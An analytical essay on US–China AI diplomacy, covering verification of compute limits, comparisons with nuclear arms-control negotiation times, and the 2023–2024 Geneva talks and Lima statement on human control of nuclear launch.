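*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines what joint checking can and cannot do. The paper, whose authors include both Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. It does not indicate government policy, but in 1958 American and Soviet scientists also discussed how to detect nuclear tests well before their governments reached an agreement.

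Much of the other recent work concerns declared data centres, where an inspector wants to know whether the chips are doing what their owner says without reading the owner's code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tests whether the electric current flowing into a chip can reveal this. It uses measurements from an Nvidia H200, including some of training hidden inside work declared as ordinary service to customers. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026) had taken up the same idea two months earlier. This work was done in a laboratory on instrumented hardware, whereas a data centre has tens of thousands of chips.

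*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a device that both sides trust on the line between a data centre and the outside world to record traffic for later checking. The design is still schematic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses data that cloud companies already collect for billing, such as hours of chip use and power draw. Software can use this data to recognise training when the customer cooperates. As of April, nobody had systematically tested that software against customers trying to fool it, so the November experiment on hidden training is a useful step.

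The fullest survey, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent layers of verification, any of which could in principle verify compliance alone once fully developed.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of its activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but determined states could probably get round them, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
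| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the taps and the analysis need development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors rerun parts of the declared work and check that it accounts for the chips' total use | Needs sensors, secure enclosures and a separate trusted computer cluster |
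| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Nearly ready, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use already, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The methods that are ready depend on people, who can be intimidated. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret training run to foreign inspectors would be taking an enormous risk, greater than an American would. Whistleblowers would therefore probably reveal more about the United States than about China, and Beijing might object to them for that reason.

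Earlier proposals rely more on physical access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many ideal technical methods are not yet feasible but argue that inspectors inside data centres can often do the same job. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, focus on detecting unauthorised development and leave the misuse of finished models to later work. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, Wasil and colleagues rely on satellites, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections of data centres and chip factories. A 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford combines most of these methods with cameras, devices on the chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and they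 differ mainly in how much technology they add.

None of this gives a forecaster a firm date. In their summary, Baker and colleagues list what engineers still have to build but don't say how many years it would take. Nuclear precedents suggest some caution, because the international network of sensors that detects nuclear tests has taken more than two decades to build, although it covers the whole planet and its treaty is not in force. A reasonable guess is that two motivated governments would need two to four years to fit sensors and taps to existing chips, and longer to develop secure new chips. Inspectors with power meters and the authority to open any door could start within a year.

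How long an agreement lasts may depend on the cost of monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each is tempted to cheat by advancing in secret, and the other needs time to detect this and respond. A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep adding chips, a follower that cheated two years later would need less than six months, so monitoring has to become faster and more expensive. In Gan's main example, the pause is worth its cost to the two countries for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents the agreement from working at all.

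These numbers rest on invented values for what each government wants, so only their direction is useful. They complicate the argument that parity helps, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's shortage of chips may make Washington less interested in a cap, but it would also make a cap easier to police.

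### Whether AI is impossible to verify

Sceptics can point to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Examining a model's internal workings has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

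AI capabilities are hard to measure, which makes a treaty that bans "dangerous AI" close to uncheckable. But the SALT negotiators could not measure military power either, so they counted launchers, which were visible, and accepted the count as a rough stand-in. The American standard, as stated in the CIA's *SALT II*, was that verification was adequate if it protected "the substance of SALT", even if it missed some minor breaches. The largest AI training runs have physical signs too, because they need tens of thousands of chips, which are made in a few factories and draw as much power as a town. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START "perhaps the closest" comparison to a limit on frontier development.

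Nuclear checks also became stronger with use. Baker finds that the best systems have had no known major failures and that each replaced a weaker one. Baker argues that governments could start with an incomplete system for AI chips as long as it gives them the authority to close its gaps later.

The sceptics have a stronger case about time. Silos remained a useful thing to count, but the number of chips that a dangerous model requires keeps falling. A cap at 10^26 or 10^27 operations looks checkable now if inspectors can enter declared sites, but a cap at 10^24 probably does not, and better algorithms may push any useful cap towards that level. A compute limit is therefore verifiable only for a time, perhaps several years, and the parties would have to use that time to agree on something better.

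The 72-month median for inspected limits, or 84 to 96 months after the adjustment for unequal sides, is a better starting point for a cap on training compute than the 44-month median for limits without inspection, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't see what it is computing. The 72 months already include the time nuclear negotiators spent on inspections. If the devices for checking chips are still unfinished when talks open, adding another 6 to 18 months seems fair. If engineers finish them before the first session, no extra time is needed. The main exception is a cap on the number or size of data centres, since satellites could check much of it. But such a cap would also restrict ordinary commercial AI, and neither government has shown any interest in doing that.

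Most of what Washington and Beijing have discussed, including statements of principle, needs no verification. In September, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported an incident channel. Each side will learn from the first real incident whether the other uses it honestly. The parallel safeguards that MacCarthy and Schonander favour also work without inspectors, because neither side gains by cheating. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) found that several past security agreements relied on voluntary compliance. A rule requiring developers to test models before release is a borderline case. The two governments could sign one quickly and compare test methods, but if either came to think it was losing the lead because of testing, it would want to see the other's results.

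## Comparing the speed of talks with the speed of AI

The number of months a negotiation took is a useful guide if the missiles or AI models under discussion change little during the talks. Missiles changed moderately during SALT I. According to Atomic Archive, Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500, while the American total stayed at 1,054. Negotiators could deal with that increase by writing a higher number into the text. They had more trouble with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), a new technology that let one missile destroy several targets.

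### Multiple warheads and SALT I

In August 1968 the United States first flight-tested multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. Time magazine reported that the new Minuteman III would carry up to three warheads and would probably be operational within two years. The air force began deploying the missile in June 1970, seven months into SALT. The 22 months from first test to deployment were shorter than the 30 months it took to negotiate SALT I.

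The postponement of the talks after the invasion of Czechoslovakia made this worse, because without it they might have begun at about the time of the first test. Satellites and radars can detect flight tests, so a ban on testing might have stopped MIRVs without any inspectors. Once the Americans had a working weapon, enforcing a ban would have required checking what was inside each missile's nose cone. In 1970 Washington proposed a ban on MIRVs with on-site inspection, which Moscow refused. Moscow proposed to ban production and deployment but not the tests it still needed to run. Neither proposal was adopted, and SALT I set no limit on MIRVs.

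American officials knew the risk of leaving MIRVs out of SALT I. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) recounts that Gerard Smith, who led the US arms control agency, warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of a deal would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to keep the American advantage in MIRVs. In June 1972 a White House official calculated that the 1,710 American missiles allowed under SALT I carried about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side. Kissinger told senators that the American lead would last through the five-year agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too.

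The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Those missiles were larger than the American ones, so each could carry more warheads, and SALT I had allowed Moscow more of them. According to a U.S. Department of Defense history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed America's most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack. The launcher limits still held, but they no longer gave the United States the security Nixon had claimed for them. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* calls the omission of MIRVs from SALT I a loophole and puts the two countries' combined increase over the next decade at 12,000 warheads.

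Negotiators spent much of the next round of talks repairing the omission. Kissinger sought Soviet concessions on MIRVs through 1973 and 1974. At Vladivostok in November 1974, the two sides agreed that each could put MIRVs on 1,320 of its 2,400 missiles and bombers, but they did not limit the number of warheads per missile. A few days later Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" (Arms Control Wonk, *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, 2009). START I, the first treaty to cap strategic warheads and enter into force, was signed almost 23 years after the first MIRV test.

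Kieninger attributes the failure to limit MIRVs to Nixon and Kissinger's ambition and their underestimate of Soviet engineers, so a quicker negotiation with the same president would probably have left them out as well. Arms Control Wonk (2016) adds that the arms race did not slow even after the ABM Treaty had ruled out national missile defences, which MIRVs were partly meant to overwhelm. SALT I was still valuable, since it stopped the Soviet Union from building some 200 new land-based missiles a year. But the deal reached in those 30 months left out the most important new weapon, so a forecaster whose question requires a limit on the most dangerous AI systems should give that figure less weight.

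### How far AI moves during a negotiation

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, then over a negotiation of *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/9)

For SALT I's 30 months, that is about 10. For the INF Treaty's 72 months, it is 2^8, or 256.

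The cost of using AI has fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. At the average rate, the cost would fall roughly 600-fold (13^2.5) in thirty months.

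Other methods give much smaller numbers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year, or about 56- to 320-fold over 30 months. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from more than 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for model quality, that roughly halves each year. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use more text to work through each problem.

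| Negotiating time | Past example | Growth in computing power sold | Fall in cost, Roodman and Bye's rate | Fall in price, Zhu's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Hotline | 1.6-fold | 3.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 14 months | Median communication channel | 3-fold | 20-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 30 months | SALT I | 10-fold | 600-fold | 6-fold |
| 44 months | Median limit without inspection | 30-fold | 12,000-fold | 15-fold |
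| 72 months | INF Treaty | 256-fold | 4.8 million-fold | 80-fold |

Roodman and Bye's measure is probably more relevant to a treaty meant to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, because a terrorist group would look for the cheapest model that works, regardless of average prices. But their figures are for running models and do not imply that the computation needed to train a model falls 600-fold in 30 months, so a forecaster shouldn't apply them to a cap on training compute.

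The figure of 4.8 million is not reliable either. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily from the first figure to the second over two years and then stays there, the cost falls about 750-fold over 30 months, which is close to the simple estimate, but about 170,000-fold over 72 months. Extrapolation is therefore reasonable over 30 months, but over six years the estimates differ too much to predict what negotiators would be limiting by the end.

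Growth in computing power has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Money could become a constraint. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and argues that building much faster would require dramatic economic changes. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of five large cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations starting in the third quarter of 2026.

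Industry analysts disagree about the near term. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect data centre construction to speed up next year, and count more than 24 gigawatts at an advanced stage. Li (2026) reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI expects that pace to slow because much of the gain came from a switch to newer chips.

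Even with a slowdown, 30 months is a long time. If the two governments had opened talks in September 2024 and taken as long as SALT I, they would not sign until March 2027. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024. The first of them scored about 137 on Epoch AI's capability scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by November 2026 the record was 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2. Developers made part of that gain with computation after the main training run. A cap drafted in early 2024 could easily have left out that computation, making it what Smith calls a permitted channel.

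### Whether speed delays or hastens an agreement

A fixed cap on the size of training runs becomes more restrictive and less useful as talks go on. Suppose negotiators begin by proposing to ban any run larger than today's largest. If the largest runs grow as fast as chip sales, then after 30 months the cap would be a tenth the size of the runs the leading companies want to do. Meanwhile, better algorithms would let developers build a dangerous model without reaching the cap. Companies would lobby harder against the cap, while security officials would lose interest in it.

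Limits on access to a capability can also go out of date. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. An agreement to keep some ability inside guarded data centres might therefore have about a year to take effect, unless it also stopped developers from releasing such models. A statement of principle, such as a promise that humans will decide on nuclear launch, means the same even after a tenfold rise in computing power.

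The speed of AI progress also makes the country in the lead reluctant to pause. Chinese models are about seven months behind on average, so a six-month pause by American companies alone would use up most of their lead. But such a short lead also gives Washington a reason to want a joint slowdown. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026) argues that if the United States reviews its strongest models before release, it will press China to do the same, so that it isn't "the only side hitting the brakes". Some Chinese observers it cites suspect that Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large.

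The best argument for expecting a fast agreement is that AI may frighten both governments. Geopolitechs compares the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, a model very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. It says the crisis helped bring about the 1963 test ban.

The dates partly support the comparison. Washington and Moscow signed the Hotline agreement less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban a little over nine months after it. But the United States had already proposed the Hotline in April 1962 and, with Britain, had offered a test ban that left out underground tests in August 1962. The crisis seems to have made leaders willing to accept existing proposals. It did not settle the argument over inspections, which the test ban avoided. The first limits on long-range missiles came almost ten years after the crisis.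 By then, the Soviet Union had expanded its force of land-based intercontinental missiles from a few dozen to about 1,500, partly to avoid facing another confrontation from a position of weakness.

Other scares fit the same pattern. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, which is a kind of incident channel. In November 1983, by contrast, the Soviets walked out of the INF talks in the same month that a NATO exercise may have led some Soviet officials to fear a real attack, though historians dispute how seriously. Geopolitechs lists several shocks that led to new rules but none that didn't, so its list can't show how often alarm leads to new rules.

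The evidence linking Mythos to US–China talks is mostly timing. The US and Chinese governments had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and on 24 April a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) also cites Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a reason to talk, because such models had found security flaws that experts missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Bessent was warning banks about attacks at the time.

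There are explanations for the talks other than alarm. The presidents were going to meet anyway and needed things to discuss. Singer notes that China had begun to invest more in AI safety since the failed dialogue of 2024. Bessent said that Washington could talk because it was ahead, which doesn't suggest alarm. The fear may also have been mainly American, since Geopolitechs describes Chinese officials and companies as more concerned with chip restrictions and existing regulation. In October 1962, by contrast, both leaders had reason to think they might be at war within days. A reader commenting on the Geopolitechs essay adds that people had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster.

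Mythos probably brought the talks forward and helped to put attacks by criminals and terrorists on the agenda. The two governments agreed on their dialogue and incident channel in September, about five months after the announcement. That is close to the timing after Chernobyl and somewhat faster than the Hotline. If a future incident frightens both governments, a forecaster could reasonably expect a new channel or statement within five to eight months, instead of the usual 14 to 17 months of negotiation for a channel. The record does not justify shortening the estimates for a verified limit. Alarm may shorten talks on limits and obsolescence may lengthen them, and it is unclear which effect is stronger.

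### Agreements that can change

Negotiators can try to allow for change, most simply by making an agreement short-lived. SALT I's Interim Agreement ran for only five years, on the assumption that a better treaty would replace it. When it expired in October 1977, SALT II was unfinished, and each government said it would keep to the old limits for the time being. A forecasting question on whether a binding limit was in force in 1978 would have resolved as no, even though both sides were still observing the old limits.

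An adjustable threshold sets a number together with a procedure for changing it. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 operations and lowers the cap threefold each year to keep up with better algorithms (an invented rate). After 30 months the cap would be

10^26 / 3^2.5 ≈ 6 × 10^24

A 90-day run of that size needs about 2 megawatts, too little for satellites to find reliably. The two governments would therefore have to agree at the start to inspections they might not need for two years.

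The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that adjustment can work. Its members can tighten existing controls without ratifying a new treaty, by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus. But in an agreement between two countries, neither can outvote the other. Unless the schedule is automatic, each government can block every change, and the one that benefits from an outdated number has a reason to. An adjustable cap should count as a limit from the day a first number binds both sides, so a text that leaves the number to later talks shouldn't count yet.

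In a framework with technical annexes, governments sign a few pages of general duties and leave definitions, numbers and inspection methods to documents that experts can revise. New START had a short treaty, a longer protocol and detailed annexes, and a joint commission could change the protocol and annexes as long as the changes didn't affect the parties' basic rights and duties. This structure suits model testing because, as Singer points out, models change after release when developers update them and users discover new abilities. Particular tests would soon be out of date, so listing them in an annex rather than the treaty would let experts replace them.

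Governments may sign the framework and never finish the annexes. The ozone negotiators adopted a framework convention in March 1985 and the protocol with limits 30 months later. Clinton and Yeltsin's 1997 framework for START III never led to a treaty. A forecaster should expect a bare framework about as soon as a statement of principle or a channel, but use the longer times for the first annex that limits anything. The framework alone could resolve a question about "an agreement on AI" years before a question about a verified limit resolves.

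SALT I also created the Standing Consultative Commission, under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty. It met at least twice a year to discuss doubts about compliance, agree on procedures for dismantling weapons and consider ways to strengthen the treaty. Its delegates worked out many technical details in private. But the commission could not limit MIRVs, because the governments had left them out of the agreements it worked under, and it could not force a government to comply. When the United States complained in the 1980s about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, years of meetings did not settle the matter, and the Soviet government admitted only in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

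A commission on AI could meet whenever a new kind of model appeared, without waiting for a summit. Creating one should count as opening a communication channel, since regular meetings do not limit anything. Its later decisions are harder to classify. If it lowered a cap already in force, that would adjust an existing agreement, but if it extended the cap to computation after training, most people would call that a new limit, even without a signing ceremony. A forecasting question needs to specify in advance whether such a decision counts. Officials in the SI Dialogue are supposed to meet regularly, as in the SALT commission, but they have no treaty to interpret or update.

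## Dating the first AI talks and the 2024 statement on nuclear launch

The SI Dialogue is the second attempt by Washington and Beijing to hold regular government talks on AI. The first began with a summit in November 2023 and lapsed after one session. Six months after that session, Biden and Xi nevertheless issued the Lima statement on human control of nuclear launch. The statement is the only US–China agreement on AI before 2026 that a forecaster can time from start to finish.

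### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California. Before the summit, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said the White House wanted to limit the role of AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send launch orders. The South China Morning Post predicted a pledge that would also ban AI from autonomous weapons such as drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

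The presidents made no such pledge. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, they did not set up formal talks on the nuclear question either, but left it to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi. On AI in general, however, the White House announced that they would "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result and found the Chinese statement vaguer, though Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the same agreement.

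Those talks took six months to arrange, and the two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which included officials from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, co-chaired the meeting with them, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese readout. Yang brought officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

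The Americans wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI. Before the talks, US officials said that they sought no joint statement and that their technology controls were "not up for negotiation", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the Chinese delegation argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and protested against US "restrictions and repression". The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

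Most American commentators judge the meeting a failure. Ryan Hass, director of Brookings' China centre, called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026), because the sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the results. Singer explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same mismatch.

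The attendance lists support only part of this. China's delegation included its science and industry ministries, and the two Americans in charge came from the White House and the State Department. The difference in aims is much clearer, since China raised the export controls that the United States had refused to negotiate. More engineers would not have resolved that disagreement, and it could recur in any later talks.

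The Geneva meeting met Washington's modest goals of exchanging views and opening a channel. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) conceded that the meeting produced no significant results but said that the two sides had identified risks that needed more work. The Chinese scholar Peng Nian called the meeting "a good beginning" in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI* (Peng, 2024).

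The two governments never used the channel again. In late August 2024, Sullivan and Wang agreed in Beijing to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), but they announced no date. Trump won the US election ten weeks later, and the second round did not take place after he returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026).

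### The wording of the Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru. There they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The sentence appears in the middle of a paragraph about AI, though it does not mention AI itself.

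The presidents signed no joint text. Washington published one account of the meeting, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two: *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) and, a few hours later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

| Text | Verb for human control of nuclear use | Need to address AI risks | Care in developing military AI |
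|---|---|---|---|
| US readout | "affirmed" | Included | Included |
| Main Chinese readout | "stressed" | Omitted | Omitted |
| Chinese spokesperson's overview | "affirmed" | Included | Included |

The choice of verb probably means nothing, because the Chinese-language original, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, uses neither verb. In it, the presidents simply agree that human control "should" be kept. The omissions are more interesting, since Beijing was willing to endorse the sentence on military AI but left it out of its main account.

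The statement of principle has no legal force, and either government could abandon it without notice. A reporter asked Sullivan that day whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out, and he answered, "No, obviously not" (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024)). In a 2026 interview with PBS, Sullivan described the statement as an agreement that the two countries "would ensure" that AI never made the decision. This is stronger than the text, in which the presidents affirm a need but do not commit to anything. A forecasting question about "commitments" on AI could resolve differently depending on which version its author has in mind.

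The statement is also narrower than a promise that the United States, Britain and France had already made. In France, the United Kingdom and the United States' *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), the three governments promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The words "informing and executing" cover what happens before and after a leader decides. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision, and so left out several things:

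- **Early warning.** A machine may still tell a leader that missiles are on the way. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Human control of the launch decision gives less protection if the human has only minutes and trusts the machine.
- **Decision support.** Software may assess the attack, rank the possible responses and recommend one.
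- **Conventional weapons.** The separate sentence on military AI asks only for prudence. It would allow a drone that selects its own targets.
- **Checking.** Neither government offered the other any evidence of how its launch systems work, and there is no procedure for raising a doubt.

The presidents did not define "human control" either. An officer who approves whatever a computer recommends might satisfy the wording.

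### How China came to accept it

The 2022 promise covered the three governments' own forces. Washington began asking others to match it in February 2023, when it included similar wording in a draft political declaration on military AI open to all countries. It removed that wording before publishing the final version in November. According to Lawfare, US official Bonnie Jenkins said the sentence might have become an obstacle for other governments.

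Sullivan made the appeal more directly in a speech on 2 June 2023 (Arms Control Association, *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*). He proposed that the nuclear powers agree to keep a human in the loop (Deccan Herald, *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*). The failed attempt at Woodside came five months later. In May 2024 another US official urged China and Russia to match the American promise.

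China initially refused to commit to keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions. In June 2024 Chhabra told a conference that all countries should make this commitment and that China did not agree. Its officials had rejected such limits in Geneva, according to The Washington Times (2024). The newspaper paraphrased this part of Chhabra's remarks, so it is unclear whether the Chinese delegation objected to the principle or only to signing an American text. In September China also declined to endorse a document from a Seoul summit on military AI. That document contained the broader language about informing and executing decisions.

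Two months later Xi accepted the narrower sentence. The obvious explanation is that both the wording and the setting had changed, from a document for many countries to a meeting between two presidents, though no Chinese official has confirmed this. When asked in Lima how Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had the agreement at Woodside and now had it.

Sullivan's later essay adds that Chinese officials are generally sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. If Beijing agreed with Washington, it would be seen to differ from Moscow. Soon after Woodside, Lawfare had also suggested that negotiators tend to value an offer less when a rival makes it, and that Washington was offering only to repeat an existing promise. It added that a shared view "may take a while". It took about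 a year, so it may be a mistake to read too much into a first refusal.

Three other American proposals from the arms control meeting of November 2023 did not get that far: notices of missile launches, a crisis hotline and measures to avoid incidents in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that China had given no substantive response to any of them by the following May. It suspended the consultations in July. All three proposals would have required China to set up a procedure or share information, while the fourth, which succeeded, required neither.

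This complicates the ranking of agreements by difficulty. The US and the Soviet Union negotiated channels quickly, but in 2024 China ignored an American proposal for a channel while accepting a statement of principle. A forecaster should therefore allow for a longer wait for a channel with China on nuclear weapons.

### Whether the statement was worth anything

Some people think the two sides gave up nothing by making the Lima statement. Six months before it, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) quoted Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, calling strict human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear." MacCarthy and Schonander think each government would have kept humans in charge whatever the other did. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

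This criticism is fully justified for the United States, which had made a broader promise in 2022. It repeated the prohibition in a national security memorandum the month before Lima, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes. China probably conceded little too, since its leaders already keep nuclear weapons under tight central control and had no known plan to automate a launch. But Scharre pointed out that China's military had made no such promise before. Beijing gave up the option of staying silent and accepted some public distance from Russia.

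Defenders of the statement value it more for the precedent than for its content. Sullivan argues that it proved the two countries could manage a risk together while competing hard, and that with Beijing there is "no such thing as low-hanging fruit" on security. He negotiated the statement, so he has an interest in its being seen as important. Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University also call it an important public consensus on military AI, and wrote in May 2026 that other countries were watching whether the two governments would uphold or expand it. CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung* describes it as a sign that the two sides had been holding much deeper talks than outsiders had guessed. That seems generous, given that China had left the other three proposals unanswered.

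Both sides of this dispute can be right, because the promise changed little about how either country handles its weapons but ended a long Chinese refusal to say anything jointly with Washington about AI and nuclear launch. If a statement that required almost nothing of either country still took a year, the delay must have come mainly from Beijing's reluctance to agree with Washington in public, and a more demanding text would face the same reluctance before anyone discussed its terms.

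### Three ways to time it

| Clock starts | Date | Months to Lima |
|---|---|---|
| First public US call for the nuclear powers to agree | 2 June 2023 | 17 |
| Woodside summit | 15 November 2023 | 12 |
| Geneva meeting | 14 May 2024 | 6 |

Nobody has published the date when an American official first raised the idea with Beijing in private. Sullivan's June 2023 speech is the best substitute because it was addressed to a small group of governments that included China's. Counting from the February 2023 draft declaration instead would give 21 months.

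By the standard applied to the US–Soviet agreements, the waiting time was therefore about 11 months, from the speech to the first formal session in Geneva, and the negotiating time was six months. The six months are the least reliable of the three figures, because Geneva was a general discussion of AI and the sentence on nuclear launch seems to have come out of the separate contacts between Sullivan and Wang. Sullivan's recollections differ slightly. He wrote in his essay that the negotiation took "more than a year", which implies a start before Woodside, but said in the PBS interview that it took "nearly a year", which implies a start just after.

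Twelve months is the most useful figure, but it partly reflects the timing of summits. Biden and Xi did not meet in person between Woodside and Lima, so a sentence meant for a presidential meeting had to wait for Lima. Negotiators might have finished it earlier, although China's refusal in Seoul suggests that it was not ready much before the autumn. Forecasts of when the next statement will appear should start with the dates of planned summits.

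The closest match among the US–Soviet agreements is Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 Geneva statement, which took two days to negotiate, much less time than the Lima statement. But Reagan had been saying publicly since April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, 43 months before Gorbachev joined him. Measured from the first public use of the words, the Lima statement was faster. The Shenzhen declaration was quick partly because it reused Reagan's sentence. The range of days to two months given earlier for statements of principle therefore suits familiar wording, while six to 12 months is a better estimate for a sentence that China has not accepted before.

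We can't infer much about a verified limit from these figures, because the Lima statement required no counting, no inspections and no changes to any company's plans. Sullivan values the statement highly but thinks AI will need "more innovative approaches than arms control", partly because the threats also come from terrorists and from AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

The statement should still move a forecast slightly. Suppose a forecaster had given a 20 per cent chance that China was the kind of partner that would accept a verified AI limit within ten years. Suppose too that such a partner would have joined the Lima statement with a probability of 90 per cent, and a partner unwilling to accept limits with a probability of 70 per cent, because the statement was so cheap. The chance after Lima is then

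0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.24

or 24 per cent. These inputs are invented, but any reasonable choice gives a small change, since both kinds of partner would probably have said yes.

### The gap of 2025

The two governments held no official AI session in 2025. A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed building on the Lima statement with an official dialogue on military AI, but neither government took up the idea that year.

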